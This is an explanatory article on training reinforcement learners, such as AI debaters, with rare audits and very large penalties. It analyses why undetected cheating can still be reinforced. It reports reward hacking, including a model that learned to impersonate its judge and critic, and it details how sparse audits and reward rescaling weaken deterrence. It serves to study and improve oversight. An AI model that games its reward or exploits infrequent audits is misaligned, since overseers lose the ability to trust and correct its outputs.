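# Training reinforcement learners against rare, very large penalties

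## Why would anyone train a learner with rare, severe penalties?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, a judge or a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. This is less effective when a fault is hard to see. If a trainer can check only one attempt in fifty, the fault goes unpenalized in the other forty-nine. An obvious response is to penalize it very heavily when a check finds it. There is a well-known argument in economics that this should work, and that it should be the cheapest way to deter. Whether it works on a neural network depends on how the training algorithm handles a very large negative score that seldom occurs.

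### Debaters and the cost of checking them

AI debate shows why a trainer might be tempted to use rare, severe penalties. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through self-play in a zero-sum game, in which two agents argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. The method is meant for questions too hard for the judge alone, where an answer may contain a flaw that a person would miss. The opponent earns its reward by pointing out the flaw. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question and which may not always hold. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute's plan for showing that a debate-trained system is safe, includes obfuscated arguments among its unsolved problems. These are long chains of reasoning whose flaw neither side can locate.

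Suppose several experts could find any flaw in a debate transcript by spending a week on it. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, and suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. The experts' check, called an *audit*, would then cover only a small fraction of *rollouts*, the complete attempts (here, whole debate transcripts) sampled from the model during training.

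In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the reward comes from a weaker model acting as judge and involves no audits. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics in two roles. As "Alice", the model wrote a solution, and as "Bob", it wrote a short critique. The judge, which stayed frozen throughout, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of favorable votes (0.75 for six out of eight), and Bob's was the remaining share.

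Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge. Reward rose while accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The gain was only about two percentage points, but accuracy also held up as training went on, which Kenton and colleagues consider the more useful result.

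Their training used mild penalties that applied every time. A malformed reasoning trace received a reward of −1, and a critique over its word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. A flaw that both the critic and the judge missed drew no penalty. Because the judge ruled only on the final answer, bad reasoning that happened to reach a correct answer could also earn full reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have humans audit the results and revise the rules of the debate. A trainer could go further and feed the audit back into the reward by penalizing the flawed argument itself, but would then have to decide how large the penalty should be.

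### Becker's argument

The standard answer comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker's offender commits an offense when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from the offense, f for the punishment, p for the probability of conviction and U for the offender's utility. The expected utility of the offense is

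p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

A risk-neutral offender is indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff, so U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − pf. Only the product pf matters, so halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offenses unchanged. But it lowers the cost of enforcement, because catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders, society loses least by setting p arbitrarily close to zero and raising f to compensate.

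Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders quotes this line in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* and applies it to AI training. He proposes finding a test that detects forbidden behavior with any probability above zero, then making the negative reward inversely proportional to that probability. One of his examples is a system that writes critical essays and might plagiarize from a library too large for its supervisor to search. The supervisor compares each essay with a few books and gives the system a large negative reward if any of them match.

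Becker's result depends on attitudes to risk. Severity works even better on offenders who dislike gambles, because a small chance of a very large penalty deters them more than a certain penalty of the same average size. Becker thought that most actual criminals like gambles, which makes them respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Judges had long held that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the sentence, and data on seven felonies across American states usually showed the same pattern.

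A reinforcement learner seems to fit the risk-neutral case much better than people do, because its standard objective is expected reward, which is linear in reward. Severe penalties are also easier to impose than in Becker's setting, where prisons cost money and juries may be reluctant to convict. In training, the designer only has to change a number in a configuration file.

### A worked example

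Consider the smallest possible case. A debater can write an honest argument, which earns 0, or a flawed one, which earns +1 unless an audit catches it. Audits fall at random on a fraction p of rollouts and never miss a flaw, and a flaw that an audit catches earns −M. The average reward of a flawed argument is then

(1 − p) − pM.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once M exceeds (1 − p)/p. With audits on 2% of rollouts, the threshold is 0.98/0.02 = 49. The product pM is the *expected penalty*, and it equals 2 in each of the following three settings.

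| Audit probability p | Penalty M | M at which cheating breaks even | Average reward of a flawed argument | Audits per 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | −1.2 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 49 | −1.02 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 999 | −1.001 | 10 |

In each row the penalty is at least twice what deterrence requires, and honesty is better by about one point on average. The averages differ slightly because an audit that catches a flaw also removes the +1, which happens more often when audits are frequent. The last row gives about the same incentive with 10 audits as the first does with 2,000. By Becker's reasoning, a trainer should prefer the last row, and should audit even less if the budget is tight. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a family of settings like this an equal-expected-penalty line. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence along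 this line, and the paper tests that prediction on a small language model.

The example fixes the audit rate in advance, and this matters more than it may seem. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, let the auditor be a second learner, which earns a reward for each correct catch and pays for each audit. They measure the deterrent on the first learner, the solver, as

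p(r_A − r_M) − Ω,

where r_A is the reward for acceptable work, r_M the reward after an audit finds misconduct, and Ω the solver's private gain from misconduct. Set r_A = 0, Ω = 1 and r_M = −(M + 1), and this quantity turns positive at exactly the threshold above. (The extra 1 cancels the gain, which in their model the solver keeps even when an audit catches it.)

If the auditor also adapts, the only equilibrium in the interesting range is mixed. In that equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's own payoffs, not on the size of the punishment. A heavier punishment only lowers the audit rate. A trainer can avoid this problem by auditing at random, at a rate set beforehand.

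### How a policy changes in training

Becker's argument says nothing about how an offender comes to respond to the expected penalty. For a neural network, the answer lies in the training algorithm. The *policy* is the model regarded as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model an action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Policy-gradient* methods sample rollouts from the policy and then adjust the network's parameters θ so that each sampled action becomes more or less probable, according to how well things turned out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the update direction as the average, over the sampled actions, of

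∇θ log π(a|s) · A.

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇θ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. A is the *advantage*, the reward that followed minus a *baseline*, which is an estimate of what the policy would have earned on average. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting this baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

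Suppose the debater cheats half the time in the middle setting, with p = 0.02 and M = 100. The average reward is −0.51. Relative to that baseline, an honest argument has an advantage of +0.51, a flawed argument that escapes audit has +1.51, and a flawed argument that an audit catches has −99.49. Undetected cheating is therefore reinforced more strongly than honesty, and the penalty that counts against cheating appears in only one rollout in a hundred, on average.

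Many methods take the baseline from a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward. (This critic is unrelated to the debater who writes critiques.) *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a training loop in which the critic can learn by reducing the squared error (V − V_target)², where V is its prediction and V_target is a value computed from the sampled rewards.

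*PPO*, or proximal policy optimization, combines a critic with a limit on how far each update can go. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good action beyond 1.2 times its old probability, or for cutting a bad one below 0.8 times. Without some such limit, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, maximizing ρA would produce excessively large updates. The same formula appears, as the standard starting point for language models, in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

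*GRPO*, group relative policy optimization, does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

The division puts every group on a common scale, whatever the size of its raw rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies audits and penalties under this scheme, using programming problems.

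Trainers often add *KL regularization*, a charge for moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y that the policy π produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favor outputs to which the reference model gives little probability. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.005 in their main runs. At that rate a policy that has drifted by 20 nats, the unit of the divergence, pays 0.1 in reward.

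### From expectation to samples

In one respect Becker's equivalence carries over to training almost intact. Let q be the probability that the debater cheats, and let a single parameter θ control it through q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the average reward with respect to θ is

q(1 − q) · [(1 − p) − pM].

At q = 0.5, this is −0.30, −0.255 and −0.25 for the three settings in the table. Averaged over infinitely many rollouts, a plain policy gradient discourages cheating about equally in all three.

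Becker's offender acts on an expectation, even if only a rough one. Saunders states the matching assumption for an AI system, that the learner has to model the altered rewards correctly. A policy-gradient update neither needs nor uses such a model. It uses the rewards in the current sample, and no training run averages over infinitely many rollouts. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" in a similarly narrow sense, to mean that the training signal makes a behavior more probable, whatever the model reasons about its rewards, if anything.

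A penalty does not deter a learner until a sampled rollout receives it. The *effective penalty* is how strongly it then discourages the behavior, after scaling, clipping, normalization and the KL penalty. Lowering p from 0.2 to 0.001 while raising M from 10 to 2,000 keeps the expected penalty pM at 2, but some step between the audit and the weight update may still change the effective penalty.

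## What does the learner see when the penalty almost never arrives?

In most batches, the learner is rewarded for cheating and never penalized. Each update uses one batch of rollouts, which the algorithm then discards. Wang and colleagues use batches of 512 rollouts, with eight samples for each of 64 prompts. If the debater cheats in 10% of its arguments, about 51 arguments per batch are flawed. If each flawed argument is penalized with probability p, the expected number of penalties per batch is 512 × 0.1 × p, and the chance of a batch without any is (1 − 0.1p)^512.

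| Audit probability p | Penalty M | Penalties per batch | Chance of a batch with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

The expected penalty is 2 in every row, but in the last row, 19 out of 20 batches contain no penalty. The update from each of those batches is the same as it would be without audits.

### Why severity adds noise

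A flawed argument earns +1 with probability 1 − p and −M with probability p. The variance of an outcome with two possible values is the product of their probabilities times the squared gap between them. The gap here is M + 1, so the standard deviation of a flawed argument's reward is

(M + 1) · √(p(1 − p)).

The standard deviation of the reward is 4.4, 14 and 63 in the three settings, while the average stays close to −1. If c is the expected penalty, then M = c/p and the standard deviation is (c + p) · √((1 − p)/p), which is roughly c/√p when audits are rare. Auditing 100 times less often at the same expected penalty therefore makes the standard deviation about ten times larger, so the learner needs about 100 times as many rollouts to estimate the average reward with the same precision.

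Honest arguments always earn 0, so the algorithm must sample enough flawed ones for their average reward to be reliably below 0. A common rule of thumb is that the average should be two standard errors below 0, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. This requires n = 4 · (standard deviation / average)² flawed arguments.

| Audit probability p | Flawed arguments needed | Rollouts, at 10% cheating | Batches of 512 | Audits performed |
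|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54 | 540 | 1 | 110 |
| 0.02 | 770 | 7,700 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 310 | 160 |

The last column shows why rare audits lose much of their appeal. From the first row to the last, the share of rollouts audited falls by a factor of 200, but the trainer needs about 300 times as many rollouts to get equally clear evidence, so the total number of audits does not fall. In each row, that evidence takes between 11 and 16 actual penalties, and making the penalties larger does not reduce this number much.

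A lemma in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) explains why. If a reward is zero except on some event of probability ε, then in any parameter direction the gradient's average divided by its root-mean-square size is at most √ε. The size of the reward appears in both quantities and cancels. The lemma is used mainly for rare successes, but it also covers the penalty part of the debater's reward, where ε is 0.1 × p. The ratio for a single rollout is therefore at most 0.14, 0.045 and 0.01 in the three settings, whatever the value of M.

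A trainer could compensate with smaller steps. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote a standard bound on how much one gradient step improves the average reward J:

expected improvement ≥ (α − Lα²/2) · ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) · Var[g],

where α is the step size, g the estimated gradient and L a limit on how sharply J curves. With 512 rollouts and 10% cheating, the largest step that this bound guarantees to be an improvement is about sixty times smaller in the last setting than in the first. But Chung and colleagues show that curvature and noise do not fully explain how a policy learns, because the policy also determines which data it learns from next.

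### Drift, then a jump

In the last setting, as before, a single parameter θ sets the cheating probability q. After each batch, the algorithm adds the estimated gradient to θ, with a step size of 1 and no clipping or rescaling.

In a batch without penalties, the estimated gradient is q(1 − q), or 0.09 when q is 0.1, and the update raises cheating from 10% to 10.8%. The next batch contains more flawed arguments, so the next update is larger. After ten batches without penalties in a row, which happens about 44% of the time, the debater cheats in about 30% of its arguments.

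Suppose the first batch had contained one penalty. The 50 or so undetected flaws would still count for +1 each, but the detected one would count for −2,000. The gradient would be about −3.4, and a single update would cut cheating from 10% to below 0.4%. The changes are much smaller in the other settings. One penalty of 100 cuts cheating from 10% to 9.2%, and a typical batch with ten penalties of 10 cuts it to 9.1%. Wang and colleagues observed a similar imbalance in a language model. At a fixed expected penalty, the most negative advantage was −28.7 when 2% of rollouts were audited and −7.5 when 20% were.

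After the jump, a batch contains fewer than two flawed arguments, and at that rate a penalty arrives about once every 540 batches. The undetected flaws still push cheating back up, but slowly, because there are so few. Cheating takes about 275 batches to return to 10%, and the chance of it getting there without another penalty is about one in six. So a severe penalty can deter for a long time if it keeps its full force, but how much cheating occurs first depends on when an audit happens to catch a flaw.

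### The hot stove effect

A policy that has almost stopped trying an action collects almost no further evidence about it. This is fine if the action was cheating, but it is a problem if an auditor mistakenly flagged an honest argument of an unusual kind. One penalty of 2,000 makes such arguments very unlikely, so the policy seldom samples another that would show they are harmless.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They showed that learners that repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no dislike of risk. Slower adaptation weakens this bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with bad options. A debater that adapted more slowly would therefore cheat more before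 the penalty changed its behavior.

The learner can become biased even if it keeps trying the action. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020), a learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true average of 0. If the first two average +1, ten more samples bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the one extra sample brings it only to −2/3. Over all cases, the expected final average is −0.141 when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.705 when it is 5. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, which rare, severe penalties increase. A policy's probability of trying an action has the same effect on how much it samples, although a policy does not store an average.

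Policy-gradient training can fail in a similar way without any special penalty. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained bidders in repeated auctions, where a bid below a threshold wins nothing and costs nothing. In all three runs of one configuration, reward improved substantially, then fell to nearly zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The updates had moved the bids below the threshold, and the policy then rarely sampled a winning bid that could have moved it back above. Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, but not in every run that used a critic.

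*RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap" for language-model agents. When every attempt at a task fails, a penalty for bad actions may be the only signal that varies, and the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing. A debater could likewise learn to write arguments too empty to contain a flaw, unless it earns more reward overall for a substantive honest argument than for an empty one.

According to Chung and colleagues, a learner can avoid such traps by continuing to sample every action with sufficient probability, even those that are unlikely under its current policy. One way to do this is importance sampling, which draws rare events more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

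### Experiments with rare rewards

An early direct comparison of learning methods under this kind of rarity used rewards rather than penalties. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021), an agent had to choose a partner for a joint task. At each step it met a potential cooperator with probability p, and otherwise met someone who always refused, for a reward of 0. The episode ended with the first agreement, which was worth up to 50 when both sides invested well. Episodes could last 100/p steps, so a full-length episode offered 100 potential cooperators on average, whatever the value of p.

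Ecoffet and colleagues compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES tries many slightly different sets of network parameters, scores each on whole episodes, and moves toward those that scored best, without computing a gradient from individual actions. When every partner was a potential cooperator, the two methods performed similarly, with median scores between 45 and 48. At p = 0.1, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to the many PPO updates that contained mostly zero rewards and so carried little information.

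The result is only weak evidence that an evolution strategy would also cope with rare audits. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that CMA-ES did well because each episode was long enough to include useful meetings. A short evaluation of a debater at p = 0.001 would usually include no penalty, and the scores would be as noisy as the rewards behind them. The CMA-ES agent also earned nothing for bad behavior between the rare events, whereas an undetected cheat is rewarded.

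Later work has applied evolution strategies to language models, though with ordinary rewards for correct answers. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to raise a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce such an advantage. The two methods finished within three or four percentage points of each other, and models trained with the evolution strategy lost more of their earlier abilities.

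Methods that help with rare rewards can be harmful when the rare event is a penalty. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) multiplies each sampled action's contribution to the update by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is a sigmoid of the action's advantage times its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rare successes keep almost their full contribution, while rare failures lose most of theirs. Osband reasons that the policy already avoids those failures. In a test with inserted successes, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) found that this method made progress when one episode in 1,000 succeeded, while PPO needed about one in 100.

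If we apply the same weights to the debater with M = 100 and don't rescale rewards, then at 10% cheating an undetected flaw has a weight of about 0.93, while a detected one has an advantage near −100 and a weight of practically zero. The method would remove the penalty and keep the reward for cheating. Osband's reasoning fails here because the policy doesn't avoid cheating, which earns it a reward most of the time.

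### Seldom committed or seldom caught

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish rare events, which eventually occur whatever the agent does, from sparse rewards, which an agent may never reach because they depend on its behavior. Penalties can be scarce for either reason. A debater receives about one penalty per batch if it cheats in 10% of its arguments and audits cover 2% of them, or if it cheats in 0.2% and audits cover them all.

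When every argument is audited, every flawed one is penalized. A mild penalty is then enough, because training never rewards undetected cheating. The main danger is forgetting. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that learn from a store of recent experience. Once an agent had learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it dropped out of the store, and nothing stopped the network from drifting back. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found the same problem with a policy-gradient agent playing the video game Pong. The penalty for entering a forbidden zone exceeded the best score the agent could achieve in a game, yet its violation rate settled slightly above zero because it had to keep making the mistake to relearn that it was bad.

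When violations are common and audits seldom catch them, most samples push the learner toward violations. In navigation tests in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023), hazards triggered a penalty only 5% or 3% of the time, and the standard agents often went straight into them. More frequent audits do not always solve this. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, cheating persisted under random audits of 33% of individual answers and a penalty of −2.5, although group normalization also affected that result.

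Predicting the penalty would help if something in the rollout gave warning of it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) shows that a learner can predict some rare events from records much shorter than the typical time before one occurs, by estimating each state's value from the states that follow. This can work when more common intermediate states lead up to the rare event. Nothing in a transcript indicates whether an auditor will open it, so a learner can't predict a random audit this way.

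Penalties become even rarer as the learner cheats less. With p at 0.001 and cheating down to 1%, the average wait for a penalty is about 195 batches. If the trainer adjusts the penalty weight based on detected violations, the weight becomes noisy as a result. The trainer also learns little from a run without penalties, because even with cheating steady at 10%, there is a 36% chance that 20 batches in a row contain none.

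## What does a very large penalty do to reward scales and value estimates?

A penalty lowers the advantage of the rollout that received it and also becomes a training target for the critic, whose predictions are the baseline for every other rollout. Under a squared-error loss, the critic's correction is proportional to its error. At 10% cheating, the debater's average reward is about −0.1. If M is 2,000, a critic that predicts this average is off by about 1 when a flaw escapes and by about 2,000 when an audit catches one. In a batch of 512, the correction from that one caught rollout is about twenty times as large as the corrections from the other 511 combined.

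### How the error spreads

Suppose the critic makes a single prediction for all debates and resets it after each batch to that batch's average reward. After a batch with 50 undetected flaws and one penalty of 2,000, it predicts −3.8. In the next batch, an honest argument has an advantage of +3.8 instead of +0.1, and an argument with an undetected flaw has +4.8 instead of +1.1. The update then raises the probability of nearly everything the debater wrote.

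This cancels out over many batches, but not within one. For the debater with a single parameter, the misplaced baseline adds noise about half as large as the drift toward cheating in a batch without penalties. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when one value function covers several environments. The value can be correct on average but too high or too low for the environment a given sample came from, so the update can reinforce a poor action or weaken a good one. Giving the critic the identity of the environment consistently improved results.

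A trainer could apply this idea by giving the critic, but not the policy, a record of which transcripts an auditor opened. Honest arguments that passed an audit would then get a large positive advantage. At a 10% cheating rate, this change would remove only about a fifth of the variance in the update.

Large penalties also affect the lower layers of a neural critic. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed that updates to these layers grow with the square of the targets, because the error travels back through last-layer weights that have grown to fit the targets too. Once the weights have adapted, raising the penalty from 100 to 2,000 makes these updates 400 times larger.

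This matters more if the policy and the critic share layers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critic loss that dominates training can leave the shared layers good at predicting value but poor for improving the policy. A rare penalty makes this likely in PPO implementations that rescale advantages within each batch but don't rescale the critic's targets. In a batch of 512, no rescaled advantage can exceed about 23 in magnitude, while the critic's error is still 2,000. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that the value loss in a shared PPO network reduces the variety of features the network computes, and that this harms the policy when rewards are sparse. Separate networks avoid this problem, and *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) keeps some sharing but trains the policy and the critic in separate phases. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the problem too, although dividing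 by the group's standard deviation still alters penalties.

### Clipping the reward

The crudest remedy is to shrink the reward before the learner receives it. DQN, a 2015 agent that learned many Atari video games with one configuration, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. For the debater, clipping turns penalties of 10, 100 and 2,000 all into −1. If a fraction p of rollouts is audited, a flawed argument then earns 1 − 2p on average, so cheating is still rewarded when audits cover less than half of all rollouts.

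Clipping loses information about positive rewards too. In Atari's Bowling, it makes a strike worth no more than a single pin, as *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) points out. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that also clipped rewards, scored 30.0 at Bowling, below the 35.2 of random play. Pohlen and colleagues' agent learned from unclipped rewards and scored 216.3, compared with 161 for an average human. It also learned from expert demonstrations, so clipping may not explain the whole difference. But in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019), an agent without demonstrations or clipping also beat Rainbow at Bowling when it used undiscounted returns.

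Skiing is closer to the debater's situation because clipping destroys a penalty signal. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate, and *Agent57* (2020) notes that the agent receives this penalty only at the end of the run. Clipping reduces the final penalty to −1 however many gates the agent missed. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) concludes that an agent with clipped rewards cannot learn the game. Skiing is also difficult for reasons other than clipping, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) replaced its reward with one based on orientation, speed and changes in score to make training possible.

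Researchers kept clipping rewards because it usually works on Atari. In Hessel and colleagues' tests, an actor-critic agent (one with both a policy and a critic) performed very poorly on raw rewards, even with gradient clipping and an adaptive optimizer, and clipped rewards gave the best results overall. In many Atari games, an agent can do well by scoring often, whatever each score is worth. But a trainer who relies on rare audits needs the size of the penalty to affect what the agent learns.

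### Rescaling by a running estimate

Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change how actions rank, but that number is hard to choose before the first large penalty arrives. PopArt, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets and trains the critic on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that its unnormalized predictions stay the same. Because PopArt updates μ and σ before the critic learns from a target, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value, where β is the rate at which μ and σ adapt. Hessel and colleagues set β to 0.0003, which gives a limit of about 58.

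Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with rare, large targets. A small network learned to output integers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a step size small enough to limit the damage from these large targets, so it learned almost nothing between them. PopArt could use steps ten times larger and did much better. However, the network could identify the rare examples from their inputs, while a critic cannot predict a random audit.

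PopArt works well when all rewards are large. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) multiplied every reward in a simple game by 1,000, and an actor-critic agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it, where 1 is the best possible score. A mixture of large and small rewards is harder. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) tested PopArt on a game that begins as Pong and switches, after ten points, to one with rewards about 1,000 times larger. The agent made no meaningful progress past Pong, probably because the large rewards inflated σ, which made the small rewards negligible after scaling. For the debater with M = 2,000, σ would be about 20 and the +1 for cheating would shrink to 0.05. The penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the debater is still deterred from cheating, but it learns more slowly from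 its ordinary rewards.

The Atari game Asterix happens to contain a rare, enormous penalty. Its score counter has six digits and resets at one million, which the agent experiences as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, found that PopArt's scale jumped after such events and performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method learned stably. It divides the critic's errors by σ, where

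σ² = Var[R] + Var[γ] · E[G²],

R is the reward at each step, G is the discounted sum of later rewards, and γ is the discount factor, which drops to zero at the end of an episode. The statistics cover everything the agent has experienced, so a single event changes them less. But stable statistics do not by themselves deter the agent from incurring the penalty. In Asterix, the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset.

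Rescaling preserves the average only while the scale stays fixed. To limit the effect of a first huge reward, Schaul and colleagues use the current batch's scale whenever it is larger than σ. With the debater's penalty at 2,000, σ over all past data is about 20, but a batch of 512 that contains one penalty has a scale of about 88. The critic would divide the penalty by 88 and the rewards for most undetected flaws by 20. This cuts the expected penalty from 2 to about 0.45, so the critic would learn that cheating is worthwhile.

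### Compressing the values

Pohlen and colleagues instead compress large values with a function that grows slowly. Leaving out a small linear term, it is

h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1).

The critic learns compressed values, and the algorithm applies the inverse of h to convert them back to the original scale. If an outcome is −100 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, its true mean is −2. The compressed penalty is h(−100) = −9.05, so the average compressed outcome is 0.02 × (−9.05) = −0.18. Inverting this gives −(1.18² − 1), or about −0.4, which understates the expected penalty by four-fifths.

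*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that uses a stronger compression, symlog, for some of its predictions. Symlog is defined as sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). The table shows the value that a critic trained to convergence would give a flawed argument if it averaged after each transformation. The averages include the +1 for an undetected flaw. An honest argument is worth 0 in every column.

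| Audit probability p | Penalty M | True average | Clipped reward | Square-root compression | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.28 | +0.08 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −1.02 | +0.96 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | −1.001 | +0.998 | +0.88 | +0.98 |

Compression therefore breaks the equivalence between the three settings, and it distorts the rarest penalty most. A Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has a similar effect. With a threshold of 1, it gives a flawed argument a value of +0.98 in the middle setting.

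Pohlen and colleagues proved that their method recovers the right values if h is linear or the environment is deterministic. Neither condition holds when h is nonlinear and audits are random. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the distortion differs between actions, so it can change which action appears best. They instead average the random outcomes in ordinary units before compressing the result. This removes the bias only if the averaging becomes slow enough, so the critic again needs many samples of the penalty.

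How much this bias affects the policy depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. A value-based agent such as DQN chooses the action with the highest estimate, so with square-root compression it would cheat in the last two settings. If a policy-gradient method uses the critic only as a baseline, the advantage still contains the full −100 and the average update is still correct. The update becomes biased when the method substitutes the critic's prediction for later rewards in the rollout.

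### Predicting a distribution

A critic can also predict how likely each possible return is. DreamerV3's critic assigns probabilities to bins whose positions are close together near zero and increasingly far apart away from it. A target that falls between two bins counts partly toward each, which is called two-hot encoding. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a return of −2,000 doesn't produce larger gradients than a return of −1. The critic's prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bin positions in ordinary units. For a flawed argument in the middle setting, a well-trained critic would put 98% of the probability near +1 and 2% near −100, and predict the correct value of −1.02.

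The order of these steps matters. Disco103, an update rule found by machine search and examined by Luo in 2026, also uses two-hot targets, but it compresses values with nearly the same square-root function, averages the bins in compressed units and only then inverts the compression. This is exact for a fixed target, but with random audits it would give almost the same values as the square-root column above.

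DreamerV3 also protects policy updates from outliers by dividing returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that range is smaller. In all three settings, at 10% cheating, at most 2% of rollouts are penalized, so the penalties don't affect this range. The divisor stays at 1, and the full penalty reaches the policy with all its noise. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) keeps both the distributional critic and the percentile scaling.

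These techniques may not carry over to PPO. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested them on 57 Atari games in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. With unclipped rewards, symlog greatly improved PPO's performance, and all the techniques together recovered most of the performance of PPO with reward clipping. Two-hot encoding made PPO worse, even with symlog. None of the games involved random audits, where symlog's bias would matter most.

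A distributional critic can represent a rare loss, but it still has to learn the loss's probability. In the last setting, cheating is a bad choice only because the bins near −2,000 have a probability of 0.001. If the critic estimates that probability as 0.0004, it values a flawed argument at about +0.2. A sample of 2,000 flawed arguments, which takes about 39 batches to collect at 10% cheating, has a 41% chance of containing at most one penalty. In that case, a critic that fit the sample perfectly would rate cheating as about break-even or better.

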